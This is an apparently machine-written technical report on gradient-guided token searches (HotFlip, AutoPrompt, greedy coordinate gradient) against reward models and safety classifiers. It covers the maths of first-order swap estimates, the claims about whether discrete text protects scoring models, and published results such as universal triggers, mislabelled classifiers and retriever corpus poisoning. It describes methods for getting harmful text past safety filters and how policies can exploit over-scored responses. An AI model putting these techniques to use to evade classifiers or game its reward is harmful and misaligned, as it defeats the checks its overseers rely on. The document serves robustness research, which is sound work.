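# Gradient-guided token search against reward models and safety classifiers

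## What is being attacked, and why might discrete text protect it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how much people would like the response. A safety classifier is a neural network that takes a text and outputs the probability that the text is harmful or breaks a rule. Developers train chatbots against reward models and use safety classifiers to block bad requests and answers. This report calls both "scoring models" where the difference does not matter. In both cases, another process acts on the score, usually without anyone checking it.

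Gradient-guided token search methods find text that a scoring model scores much higher or lower than it deserves. The best known are HotFlip, AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Each starts from a string, uses the gradient of the score to estimate which replacements would change the score most, and makes replacements based on those estimates. The idea comes from work on images, where a pixel can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Text can't change that gradually, because a word either stays the same or becomes a different word, and researchers have long given this as a reason why language models are harder to attack. Whether it also makes a reward model safe to train against depends on what "harder" means.

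### Tokens, embeddings and one-hot vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models built on Meta's Llama 3, which have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and on Google's Gemma, which have about 256,000. These tokens include whole words, word fragments in many languages, scraps of computer code, emoji and several kinds of blank space.

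Each token enters the network as a vector. If the vocabulary has $K$ tokens, a token's one-hot vector has $K$ entries, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. The model also has an embedding table $E$ with $K$ rows and $d$ columns of real numbers, where $d$ is usually in the hundreds or thousands. Multiplying the one-hot vector by $E$ picks out one row, which is the token's embedding. In practice, software looks up the row directly, but writing this step as a multiplication shows where the discrete choice (which entry is the 1) enters an otherwise continuous calculation.

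After the lookup, the network doesn't require its input vectors to be embeddings of real tokens. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a reward model as a function $R(e^1,\dots,e^L)$ of $L$ vectors, which may or may not be rows of the embedding table. If one of those vectors is halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "Tuesday", the model still computes a score, even though no text corresponds to that vector and training never included one like it.

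Real text therefore occupies scattered points in a continuous space. One-token responses are few enough that Christian and colleagues scored every one on ten reward models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ ten-token responses, which is too many to score them all.

### How the scores come about

A reward model usually begins as a pretrained language model, whose last layer turns an internal vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary. Those numbers determine the next-token probabilities. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes the usual conversion, in which the developer replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number.

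People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training fits the number to their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, is that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_\ell$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell))$. Here $x$ is the prompt, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give as the conventional one:

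$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_\ell)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_w)-R_\phi(x,y_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, with $w$ marking the winner and $\ell$ the loser. If the winner scores 2 points above the loser, the model assigns 88% probability to the person's choice, and the loss for that pair is about 0.13. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the winner scores 2 points below the loser, the loss is 2.13.

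This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 12 is high or low only relative to other responses to that prompt. The loss is also computed only on the collected pairs, which are nearly all readable attempts at an answer. A string of unrelated word fragments contributes no term to the loss, so its score depends on how the network extrapolates.

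Process reward models instead score each step of a chain of reasoning, so the user has to combine several scores into one. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used the last step's score for a family of models that estimates the chance of eventual success, and the lowest step score for a family that locates the first error.

A safety classifier has a similar network but a different output stage. Its final layer outputs a number $z$, and $p=\sigma(z)$ is the estimated probability that the text is harmful. Training fits $p$ to texts that people have labelled. The operator then picks a threshold $\tau$, and the system blocks the text if $p\geq\tau$. (With more than two categories, the system usually assigns the label with the highest probability.) The probability varies smoothly with the embeddings, but the decision changes only at the threshold, so its gradient is zero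 everywhere else. A gradient-guided search therefore uses the gradient of $p$ or $z$, and succeeds once $p$ crosses $\tau$.

### What counts as an adversarial input

For a reward model, an adversarial input is a poor response with a high reward. Since rewards have meaning only by comparison, the formal test compares too. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if it produces two responses to one prompt such that

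$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2).$$

$R_{\text{gold}}$ is the reward that human values would assign. Nobody has that function, so researchers substitute human judges, a strong language model or, in simulations, a larger reward model. Two similar responses can pass this test by chance, so Bukharin and colleagues added a stricter one for their simulations, which requires $y_1$ to score above the average ordinary response on the attacked model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below the average on the gold model.

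An adversarial input to a safety classifier is a text that the classifier mislabels because of tokens someone chose to cause the error. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes the failures that such a project pays people to look for, which are clearly violent continuations that get low violence scores. An ordinary mistake looks much the same, but in the token-based case the classifier labels the original passage correctly, and the label changes after someone adds or replaces a few tokens, even though the passage is as violent as before.

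The condition "as violent as before" matters in that definition. In work on images, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the pixels that alters the label, and the size of that change is easy to measure. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that there is no obvious way to measure a comparable distance between two sentences. The common substitute is to require that the meaning stay the same, even though any reader can see the edit. Someone attacking a classifier therefore has to keep the harmful content intact while hiding it from the classifier. An attack on a reward model may not need to preserve anything, because gibberish is already a poor response and any high reward for it is an error.

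### Where a gradient can go

A scoring model computes the score from the embeddings using multiplications, additions and functions smooth enough to differentiate. The chain rule therefore gives, for every position $l$ in the text, the derivative $\partial R/\partial e^l$, a list of $d$ numbers describing how the score would change if the embedding at that position moved slightly in each direction. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute these lists for all positions at once with a backward pass. Training uses the same computation, but here the weights stay fixed and the input varies.

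The policy is the language model that developers want to improve, and it writes the responses that the reward model scores. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token and then samples one at random, a step that the derivative of the reward cannot pass through.

Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B by drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, picking A if $u<p$ and B otherwise. If $p$ rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the selected token changes from B to A in 1% of draws and stays the same in the rest. For a fixed $u$, the derivative of the selected token with respect to $p$ is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) gives this discontinuity as the reason discrete samples have no ordinary gradient. In *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*,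 He and Wu (2026) prove that for the common discrete distributions no such gradient can be exact for every differentiable function.

The average reward is another matter. In the two-token case it equals $pR(A)+(1-p)R(B)$, which is smooth in $p$ and has slope $R(A)-R(B)$. A policy can follow that slope without any derivative of $R$. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that it gives to response $y$, and $J$ for the average reward. The score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE, is then, in the form that *Back to Basics* (2024) uses for language models,

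$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ the score function, which is unrelated to the score that a reward model outputs. The baseline $b$, such as a running average of past rewards, reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. With $b=0$, the two-token policy gets an update of $R(A)/p$ when it draws A and $-R(B)/(1-p)$ when it draws B. These updates average to the correct slope.

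$R$ appears in this formula only as a number. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that the estimator uses only the function's final value, so it works for a simulator, a black box or a discrete choice. The estimate is noisy, though, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. In a response of a hundred tokens, a single reward moves all hundred token probabilities up or down together, and only averaging over many responses shows which tokens raised the reward.

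The alternative is to get rid of the draw. Let $q^l$ be the policy's list of token probabilities at position $l$, and feed the reward model the weighted mixture $e^l=\sum_k q^l_k E_k$ in place of one token's embedding $E_k$. This is a relaxation: a continuous object replaces the discrete choice. (If $q^l$ puts all its weight on one token, the mixture is that token's ordinary embedding.) The chain rule now runs from the reward all the way back to the policy:

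$$\nabla_\theta R = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial R}{\partial e^l}\; E^{\top}\, \frac{\partial q^l}{\partial \theta}$$

Computing this gradient requires backpropagating through the reward model. The product $\frac{\partial R}{\partial e^l}E^{\top}$ contains one number for every vocabulary token at every position, whereas the score-function update had one number for the whole response. Token searches use the same kind of numbers to rank candidate replacements.

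The extra information comes with a bias, because the formula is exact for the mixture but the policy must eventually emit tokens. Tejaswi and colleagues describe two ways of handling this, both imperfect. Feeding in the mixture gives the reward model vectors unlike any in its training. The straight-through method instead computes the reward and its gradient at a sampled real token, then applies that gradient as if the mixture had been the input. Both errors grow as the policy's probabilities spread over more tokens. *VGAS* (2026), a method for steering text generators towards higher reward, uses relaxed gradients where the reward is differentiable and the score-function form, which has higher variance, where it is not.

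Standard training from human feedback uses a score-function estimator, even though the reward model is differentiable and its gradient is available. Gwern's *GPT-2 Preference Learning* called this a waste and proposed dropping the policy and optimising the text directly by gradient ascent through the reward model. In the comments on nostalgebraist's *on learning to summarize* (2020), an advocate of the idea knew of nobody who had yet tried it with human feedback. Gwern also identified the most likely problem, that the optimised embeddings might not convert back into a sensible sequence of symbols.

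### Three claims about protection

The idea that discrete text protects a model comes from this difficulty. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, notes that simple gradient attacks from computer vision do not translate directly into meaningful attacks on text. *Semantic Stealth* (2024) adds that the number of possible changes grows exponentially with the length of the text. Bukharin and colleagues make the same point about reward models, but they present it as an obstacle to measuring robustness rather than as a protection.

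The argument that discrete text protects reward models and safety classifiers needs to be more precise. It could mean that badly mis-scored strings are rare (the rarity claim), that they are hard to find (the search claim), or that training does not reach them (the training claim). Each claim can be true even if another is false.

The rarity claim is that few strings of real tokens earn a reward far above their quality. A scoring model may be badly wrong over large regions of embedding space and still do little damage if hardly any real strings fall in those regions. Scoring all short strings, or a random sample of longer ones, tests the claim directly by measuring how often undeserved high rewards occur. Finding one adversarial string through a clever search shows only that such strings exist. Adversarial strings can also be a tiny proportion of all strings and still be numerous. If one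 ten-token string in a trillion were adversarial, random guessing would almost never find one, but there would still be about $10^{39}$ of them.

Those strings matter to an attacker only if a search can find them, and the search claim is that no search can do so with a realistic amount of compute, even with access to the weights. This claim matters most for safety classifiers, whose adversaries are mostly people trying to get past them. It is false if searches over real tokens routinely produce high scores that independent judges find undeserved. A failed search supports the claim only if the same search finds solutions where they are known to exist. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested the text searches of the time on problems that brute force had already shown to be solvable. The searches mostly missed the solutions, while attacks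 through continuous image inputs succeeded easily. To test whether discreteness is what stops a search, one can optimise against the same model twice, once with free vectors and once with real tokens, as Tiwari and colleagues did for a process reward model. If the free vectors also fail, something other than discreteness makes the model robust.

The training claim concerns a policy that learns from rewards without access to the reward model's gradient. A score-function update can reinforce only text the policy has sampled. A string with a probability of $10^{-40}$ under the policy will not be sampled, whatever its reward, so a reward model could be vulnerable to a deliberate search and still be safe to train against. But training changes the policy, and a string that is too unlikely to sample at the start may become likely enough if a series of likelier strings with rising rewards leads to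 it. The policy may also find a flaw using fluent prose that no token search would have tried. Tiwari and colleagues test the two threats separately for process reward models. Their token search needs the weights and produces unnatural text, while their reinforcement learning needs only reward values and produces natural text.

Testing the training claim requires training runs that track quality separately from reward. If reward keeps climbing after quality has stopped improving (over-optimisation), the policy has reached responses that the reward model over-scores, and researchers can check whether those responses resemble what a token search finds. Gwern's early runs, which used a small reward model and short pieces of music in text notation, tended to collapse into highly repetitive adversarial samples. A run in which quality holds up is harder to interpret because developers normally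 add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. This penalty can keep the policy away from strange strings whether or not discreteness would have done so. Long runs with a weak penalty or none are therefore the most relevant to the claim.

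## How can a gradient choose which token to replace?

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the reward of a 20-token response by changing one token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2.56 million possible swaps. Testing every swap with the reward model would find the best one, but an attack usually needs many swaps, and each would require millions of runs. A gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible swap, using only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

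### The first-order estimate

Hold every token fixed except the one at position $i$, and write $R(e)$ for the score as a function of the vector at that position. The current token $a$ has embedding $e_a$. If the vector moves by a small amount $\Delta$, then

$$R(e_a+\Delta)\approx R(e_a)+\Delta\cdot\nabla R,$$

where $\nabla R$ is the list of $d$ derivatives at position $i$ for the current text. Going from token $a$ to token $b$ means setting $\Delta=e_b-e_a$, which gives

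$$R(e_b)-R(e_a)\approx(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla R.$$

The right-hand side is the first-order estimate of the swap's effect on the score. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, so the estimate is large when the move from $a$ to $b$ is long and points in a direction that raises the score. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) prefer this product to cosine similarity, which measures direction but ignores length, in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

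The formula works for any differentiable score. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to find the token changes in a chain of reasoning that would do the most harm to a second model trained on that text. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, apply it to process reward models. They estimate how far the reward for a reasoning step would fall if each token in turn were replaced with a padding token, which carries little meaning. They then use these estimates to divide the reward among the tokens.

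Someone trying to lower a safety classifier's score looks for the swaps with the most negative estimates. The gradient of the probability $p$ differs from the gradient of $z$, the number $p$ is computed from, only by the factor $p(1-p)$, so both gradients rank the swaps in the same order but give estimates of different sizes. At $z=4$ the classifier is 98% sure that the text is harmful. A swap that lowers $z$ by 6 would bring the probability down to 12%, yet the estimate based on $p$ is a fall of only 11 percentage points, because $p$ changes very slowly with $z$ near 98%.

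### One backward pass for every swap

The same estimate has a second form, which explains how one backward pass can cover the whole vocabulary. If $x$ is the one-hot vector at position $i$, the embedding is $e=E^{\top}x$. The chain rule then gives the derivative of the score with respect to the $k$-th entry of $x$:

$$g_k=\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_k}=E_k\cdot\nabla R.$$

Since $e_a$ and $e_b$ are rows of $E$, the estimate for replacing $a$ with $b$ is

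$$(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla R=g_b-g_a.$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) derived it in this form for classifiers that read text one character at a time. The paper represents a swap as a vector with $-1$ in the old character's place, $+1$ in the new character's place and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the classifier's loss along that vector is the new character's one-hot gradient minus the old character's.

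Multiplying the derivatives from one backward pass by $E^{\top}$ gives $g_k$ for every token at every position. For 20 positions, 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that takes about 10 billion multiplications. A forward pass over the same 20 tokens takes about 140 billion in a model with 7 billion parameters outside its embedding table, so the ranking takes much less computation than scoring one more string.

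At any one position, $g_a$ is the same for all replacements, so a search that only compares tokens there can ignore it. A search that compares replacements across positions needs to subtract it and rank them by $g_b - g_a$. Suppose the current token has $g_a=5$ at one position and $g_a=0$ at another, and the best replacements have $g_b=6$ and $g_b=3$ respectively. Ranking by $g_b$ alone would select the first replacement, but its estimated gain is only 1, compared with 3 for the second.

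By the identity above, embedding gradients and one-hot gradients give equal estimates. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) says AutoPrompt's estimates are more accurate than HotFlip's, partly because AutoPrompt uses embedding gradients instead of one-hot gradients. But any advantage of AutoPrompt has to come from something else, such as testing several candidates at each step.

### Why a swap is not a small step

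The estimate comes from a rule about small movements, and it leaves out the terms that matter when the movement is large:

$$R(e_b)-R(e_a)=\Delta\cdot\nabla R+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta+\dots$$

Here $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the vector moves. If $\Delta$ doubles in length, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021), a paper on sampling from discrete distributions, shows that the estimate is wrong by at most $\tfrac{M}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, where $M$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. This bound guarantees a small error only when $\Delta$ is short.

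A token swap is usually not a small change to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, taking distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median is 0.106, and even the closest pair is 0.030 apart. The continuous perturbations that the paper studies are between 0.001 and 0.002, so a swap to the nearest token is typically 50 to 100 times as large. A search isn't limited to the nearest token, so its swaps can be larger still.

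Some tokens do lie close together. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds small distances among tokens such as the full stop, the ellipsis and blank space, and reports that models perform about as well after swaps between close tokens. The estimate for such a swap may well be accurate, but the swap does little for the attacker. Sorting by the estimate tends to put long steps at the top of the list, because the estimate grows in proportion to the length of $\Delta$. The possible error is also largest on those steps.

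Roth and colleagues note that the estimate assumes the score is nearly linear around the current text and the rest of the text stays fixed. They think that probably neither assumption holds in most cases. For a single swap, the other tokens do stay fixed, so only the curvature matters. The second assumption fails when an attacker uses one gradient to make several swaps. In a favourable review, changing "is" to "isn't" makes the verdict negative, and so does changing "good" to "bad", but making both changes gives "isn't bad". Adding the two estimates misses this interaction because it is in a second-order term that involves both positions. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) raises the same objection to samplers that rely on linear estimates.

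Computing a new gradient after every swap avoids most of this problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this when attacking a classifier. When they needed many altered texts for training, they took a shortcut and applied all the top-ranked character swaps from one backward pass at once.

### A worked example

A model with two-dimensional embeddings is enough to see the estimate choose badly. Let the score at one position be

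$$R(e)=2e_1+e_2-1.5\,e_1^2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two coordinates. The gradient is $(2-3e_1,\,1)$. The current token $a$ sits at $(0,0)$, where the score is 0 and the gradient is $(2,1)$. There are three possible replacements:

| Token | Embedding | First-order estimate | Second-order term | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | (1, 0) | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| $c$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.375 | 1.125 |
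| $d$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate ranks $b$ highest, although $b$ is the worst of the three. Near $a$, the score rises steeply along the first coordinate, but it then levels off and falls, so most of the gain is lost by the time the vector reaches $b$. Choosing $b$ therefore raises the score by only 0.5. If the attacker instead runs the model on the two highest-ranked tokens and keeps the better one, they choose $c$ and raise the score by 1.125.

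The error depends on the direction from $a$ to the new token as well as the distance. Tokens $b$ and $d$ are equally far from $a$, and with $M=3$ the error can be at most 1.5 for each. The estimate for $b$ is wrong by the full 1.5, while the estimate for $d$ is exact, because the score is curved along one coordinate and straight along the other.

The search continues from $c$, where the score is 1.125 and the gradient is now $(0.5,1)$. The estimated gains are $-0.75$ for going back to $a$, $-0.25$ for $b$ and $+0.25$ for $d$. But moving to $d$ would actually lower the score by 0.125. Running the model on $d$ reveals the error, so the search stays at $c$, which has the highest score of the four tokens.

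### What checking costs

The usual method is therefore to shortlist tokens using the gradient, then run the model on the resulting strings. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which studies the language model GPT-2, takes the 50 tokens with the highest gradient estimates at a chosen position, tests them directly, and makes a swap only if it increases the model's loss. With this check, errors in the gradient waste computation and cause the search to miss good swaps, but they cannot make it mistake a low-scoring string for a high-scoring one.

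Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured how much it helps to check gradient-based estimates by running the classifier. They attacked a classifier of abusive comments by changing single characters. When they chose characters and positions at random, they needed 56 changes on average to flip the classifier's label. Taking the top first-order estimate each time reduced the average to 13.8, and keeping the ten most promising sequences of changes reduced it to 4.5. Using gradients to discard poor candidates and then running the classifier on many of the rest reduced it to 3.2, but took nearly three times as long per comment as the ten-sequence search. Checking also helped less on ordinary comments. Without the 15% of comments that consisted mostly of repeated profanities, the top-estimate method needed 2.24 changes and the method with checking needed 1.66.

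An attacker who edits characters could almost do without the gradient estimate. Gil and colleagues used an alphabet of 96 characters, so a 100-character comment has fewer than 10,000 possible single-character changes. Token vocabularies are over a thousand times larger, and a 20-token string has 2.56 million possible single-token swaps. A search that scores 512 candidates at each step checks 0.02% of them. On hardware that scores 1,000 strings per second, each step takes about half a second, while checking every swap would take 43 minutes. Over 500 steps, the search takes about four minutes, and checking every swap would take about 15 days.

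Published runs are on a similar scale. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which tries to recover the input that produced a given output, ran greedy coordinate gradient for 700 steps with 700 candidates each, or about 490,700 forward passes. This is less than a fifth of the passes needed to check every swap once in the 20-token example.

Checking so few swaps can work because each step only needs a good swap, not the best one. Suppose one swap in 1,000 raises the score. Then 512 swaps chosen at random have a 40% chance of including at least one improvement. If one in 100 swaps on the gradient's shortlist is an improvement, 512 swaps drawn from the shortlist have a more than 99% chance. So the gradient can be very useful even if 99 of every 100 tokens on its shortlist don't help, provided the shortlist is better than a random selection.

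### How well do the estimates predict real swaps?

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the recommendations on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, and searched for text that activates one chosen feature as strongly as possible, rather than text that earns a high reward. For 50 features, they took the strings that earlier searches had passed through and generated 128 new swaps for each string. Half came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, and half from the model's own predictions of which tokens were likely at that point. They then checked which swaps increased the activation.

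Tokens near the top of the gradient's shortlist were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, though the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient's estimate is noisy but occasionally picks out an exceptionally good swap.

The even spread is weaker evidence against the gradient than it seems, because all of those candidates came from the best 0.4% of a 256,000-token vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the ranges with better gradients contained more improvements. The gradient was therefore useful for finding promising regions of the vocabulary, but poor for ordering the tokens within them. Some of the swaps suggested by the model's own predictions also increased the activation even though the gradient ranked them near the bottom. These were mostly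 punctuation and formatting tokens.

A single feature may be an unusually hard target. Some features respond to only one token in the vocabulary, so the gradient gives little guidance from any other token. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) reports better predictions for dense retrievers, which are networks that turn queries and passages into vectors and rank passages by how well the vectors match. Its attack writes a short passage that ranks highly for as many queries as possible. The gradient identified the best swap only 9% of the time but came within the top ten 58% of the time. A random guess would manage about 0.003% and 0.03% with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size Su and colleagues use as an illustration.

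If long steps cause the errors, shorter steps should help. Wu, Gao and colleagues tried this on ten language models while looking for glitch tokens, tokens that a model fails to repeat when asked. Their search looked for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, and considered only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one in embedding space. The search found far fewer glitch tokens without that restriction, and generally did worse as the neighbourhood widened. They attribute this to the estimate's poor accuracy over long distances. But the restriction could also have helped because glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space, as earlier work they describe had found. A search that stays near one glitch token will then come across others even if its estimates are no better.

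Step length alone does not determine how accurate the linear prediction is. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tests the same kind of prediction on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experiment shrinks one token's internal vector at one layer by a chosen fraction and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give the answer. Among the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median effect was within about 10% of the prediction. This figure comes from only eight mathematics solutions, and a median can hide large errors. Still, it suggests that a transformer can respond almost linearly when a vector shrinks without changing direction. Replacing a token also changes the vector's direction, and the results on Gemma suggest that the linear prediction is much less reliable in that case.

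The evidence for reward models is more indirect. Wu, Tan and colleagues describe their first-order token scores as potentially noisy or imprecise, and they keep the reward for the whole step as a baseline so that a few bad estimates can't dominate training. The scores do seem to carry information. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, its average accuracy was 50.6% if every token received the reward of its step, and 53.8% if the reward was divided according to the size of each token's estimate. A version that also used the sign, which an attacker needs to know, reached 52.6%. They suspect that positive and negative terms were out of balance within a step, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the signs were wrong.

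How much an attacker gains from the gradient also depends on the model under attack. Su and colleagues compared gradient-based candidates with random ones, giving both searches 150 candidates per step and 2,000 steps. They measured the share of test queries for which one planted passage reached the top 20 results. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the gradient raised that share from 31% to 66% for the retriever ANCE. For another retriever, Contriever, random candidates already reached 80%, and the gradient added 11 points. For a third, a version of DPR trained on the same dataset, both searches stayed at about 2%. The DPR result could mean that hardly any such passages exist, or that the gradient points the wrong way and the search misses them.

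## How do HotFlip, AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient search?

All the methods in this section use gradients to estimate the effects of token swaps, make a swap, and repeat. They differ in which swaps they consider and in whether they run the model before accepting one. Researchers built them to fool text classifiers, write prompts and test chatbots, but any of them can also raise or lower a reward model's score.

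### HotFlip: editing characters

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. HotFlip is designed to raise the classifier's loss on the correct label, which lowers the probability assigned to that label. It ranks every possible character substitution by a first-order estimate of how much the substitution would raise the loss.

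HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of substitutions. Inserting a letter, for example, shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip adds up the estimates for the resulting substitutions. A long series would tend to score higher than a single substitution just because it has more terms, so HotFlip divides the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of substitutions.

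Most stories need several edits, and HotFlip looks for edits that work well together by beam search. It keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts, extends each by one more edit, and keeps the best $b$ of the results. Write $J$ for the loss and $x_i$ for the text after the first $i$ edits, so that $x_0$ is the original. A sequence of $r$ edits, $c_1$ to $c_r$, then gets the score

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\partial J(x_{i-1})}{\partial c_i}.$$

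HotFlip chooses which texts to keep in the beam by summing first-order estimates, each computed from a new gradient. For $r$ edits with beam width $b$, this takes about $br$ forward and backward passes, whereas checking every substitution in a text of $L$ characters with an alphabet of $|V|$ characters would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues set the beam width to 10 and let the search edit up to 10% of a story's characters. They rejected edits that produced another word in the vocabulary, since those are more likely to change the meaning. HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required 90% confidence in a wrong label. When success required only 50% confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About 80% of the edits were substitutions. In one story, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed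 the classifier's prediction from World at 57% confidence to Science/Technology at 95%.

The edits affected people much less than the classifier. Crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the edits mostly preserved the meaning. Training on HotFlip's examples made the classifier more robust, but the attack still succeeded 69.32% of the time, down from 98.16%.

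Swapping whole words was far harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and ruled out changes to very common words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label on only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Without the rules, the search could change "good" to "bad", and the classifier's new label would be correct. An attack on a reward model can drop such rules because it doesn't need to preserve the text's meaning.

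### One string for many inputs

HotFlip edits one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for a short string, or trigger, that causes the same error when placed in front of any input. If $t$ is the trigger, $x$ an input from a dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $f$ the model and $\tilde y$ the label that the attacker wants, the search looks for

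$$\arg\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y,\,f(t;x))\big].$$

The search averages the loss and its gradient over a batch of inputs. It starts from a string such as "the the the" and works from left to right. At each position, it shortlists the tokens with the best first-order estimates (20 in most of the experiments), puts each into the trigger, and runs the model on the batch. It then keeps the strings with the lowest actual loss and moves to the next position. Having several candidates to choose from greatly improved the triggers.

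The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for a classifier of film reviews. Placing these three words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had banned words that express an opinion, so the search couldn't insert "terrible".

They also attacked models that take two sentences and predict whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One of these models correctly labeled 89% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of those pairs as contradictions. Adding "championship", which has no obvious link to contradiction, lowered its accuracy on those pairs even further, to 0.06%. The search used two models, and the triggers it found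 worked just as well on a third.

Much of this vulnerability came from the training data. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradictions in that dataset, and Wallace and colleagues found that words chosen by this statistical association alone, without any gradient, also worked. Adding "no" reduced accuracy on the same pairs to 2.26%.

Word counts do not explain every trigger, though. For a model that answers questions by selecting a phrase from a paragraph, the search found a trigger that made the model answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. Adding only "new york" did so for 16.9%, and the best of twenty triggers built from word counts for 19.9%. The search can therefore find token combinations that simple statistics would miss, as well as shortcuts they would reveal.

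### AutoPrompt: the same search put to good use

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same procedure to help BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in missing words. To classify a review, it appended a few trigger tokens and a blank, then added up the probabilities of words filling the blank that stood for each label, such as "marvelous" for a positive review. The search chose trigger tokens to make the correct labels as probable as possible across a set of labelled examples.

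Each step of AutoPrompt works on one trigger position. It uses the gradient, averaged over a batch, to shortlist $k$ tokens for that position (10 or 100 in the experiments on reviews). It then runs the model with each candidate on a second batch and keeps the best one. After every iteration, it evaluates the prompt on held-out examples, and it returns the best prompt from the whole run.

On film reviews, the search raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% with a hand-written prompt to 82.3%, and RoBERTa's from 85.2% to 91.4%. It also found prompts for retrieving facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. With these prompts, BERT's first answer was correct for 43.3% of the facts, compared with 31.1% with hand-written prompts and 34.1% with the best earlier method that used one prompt per type of fact.

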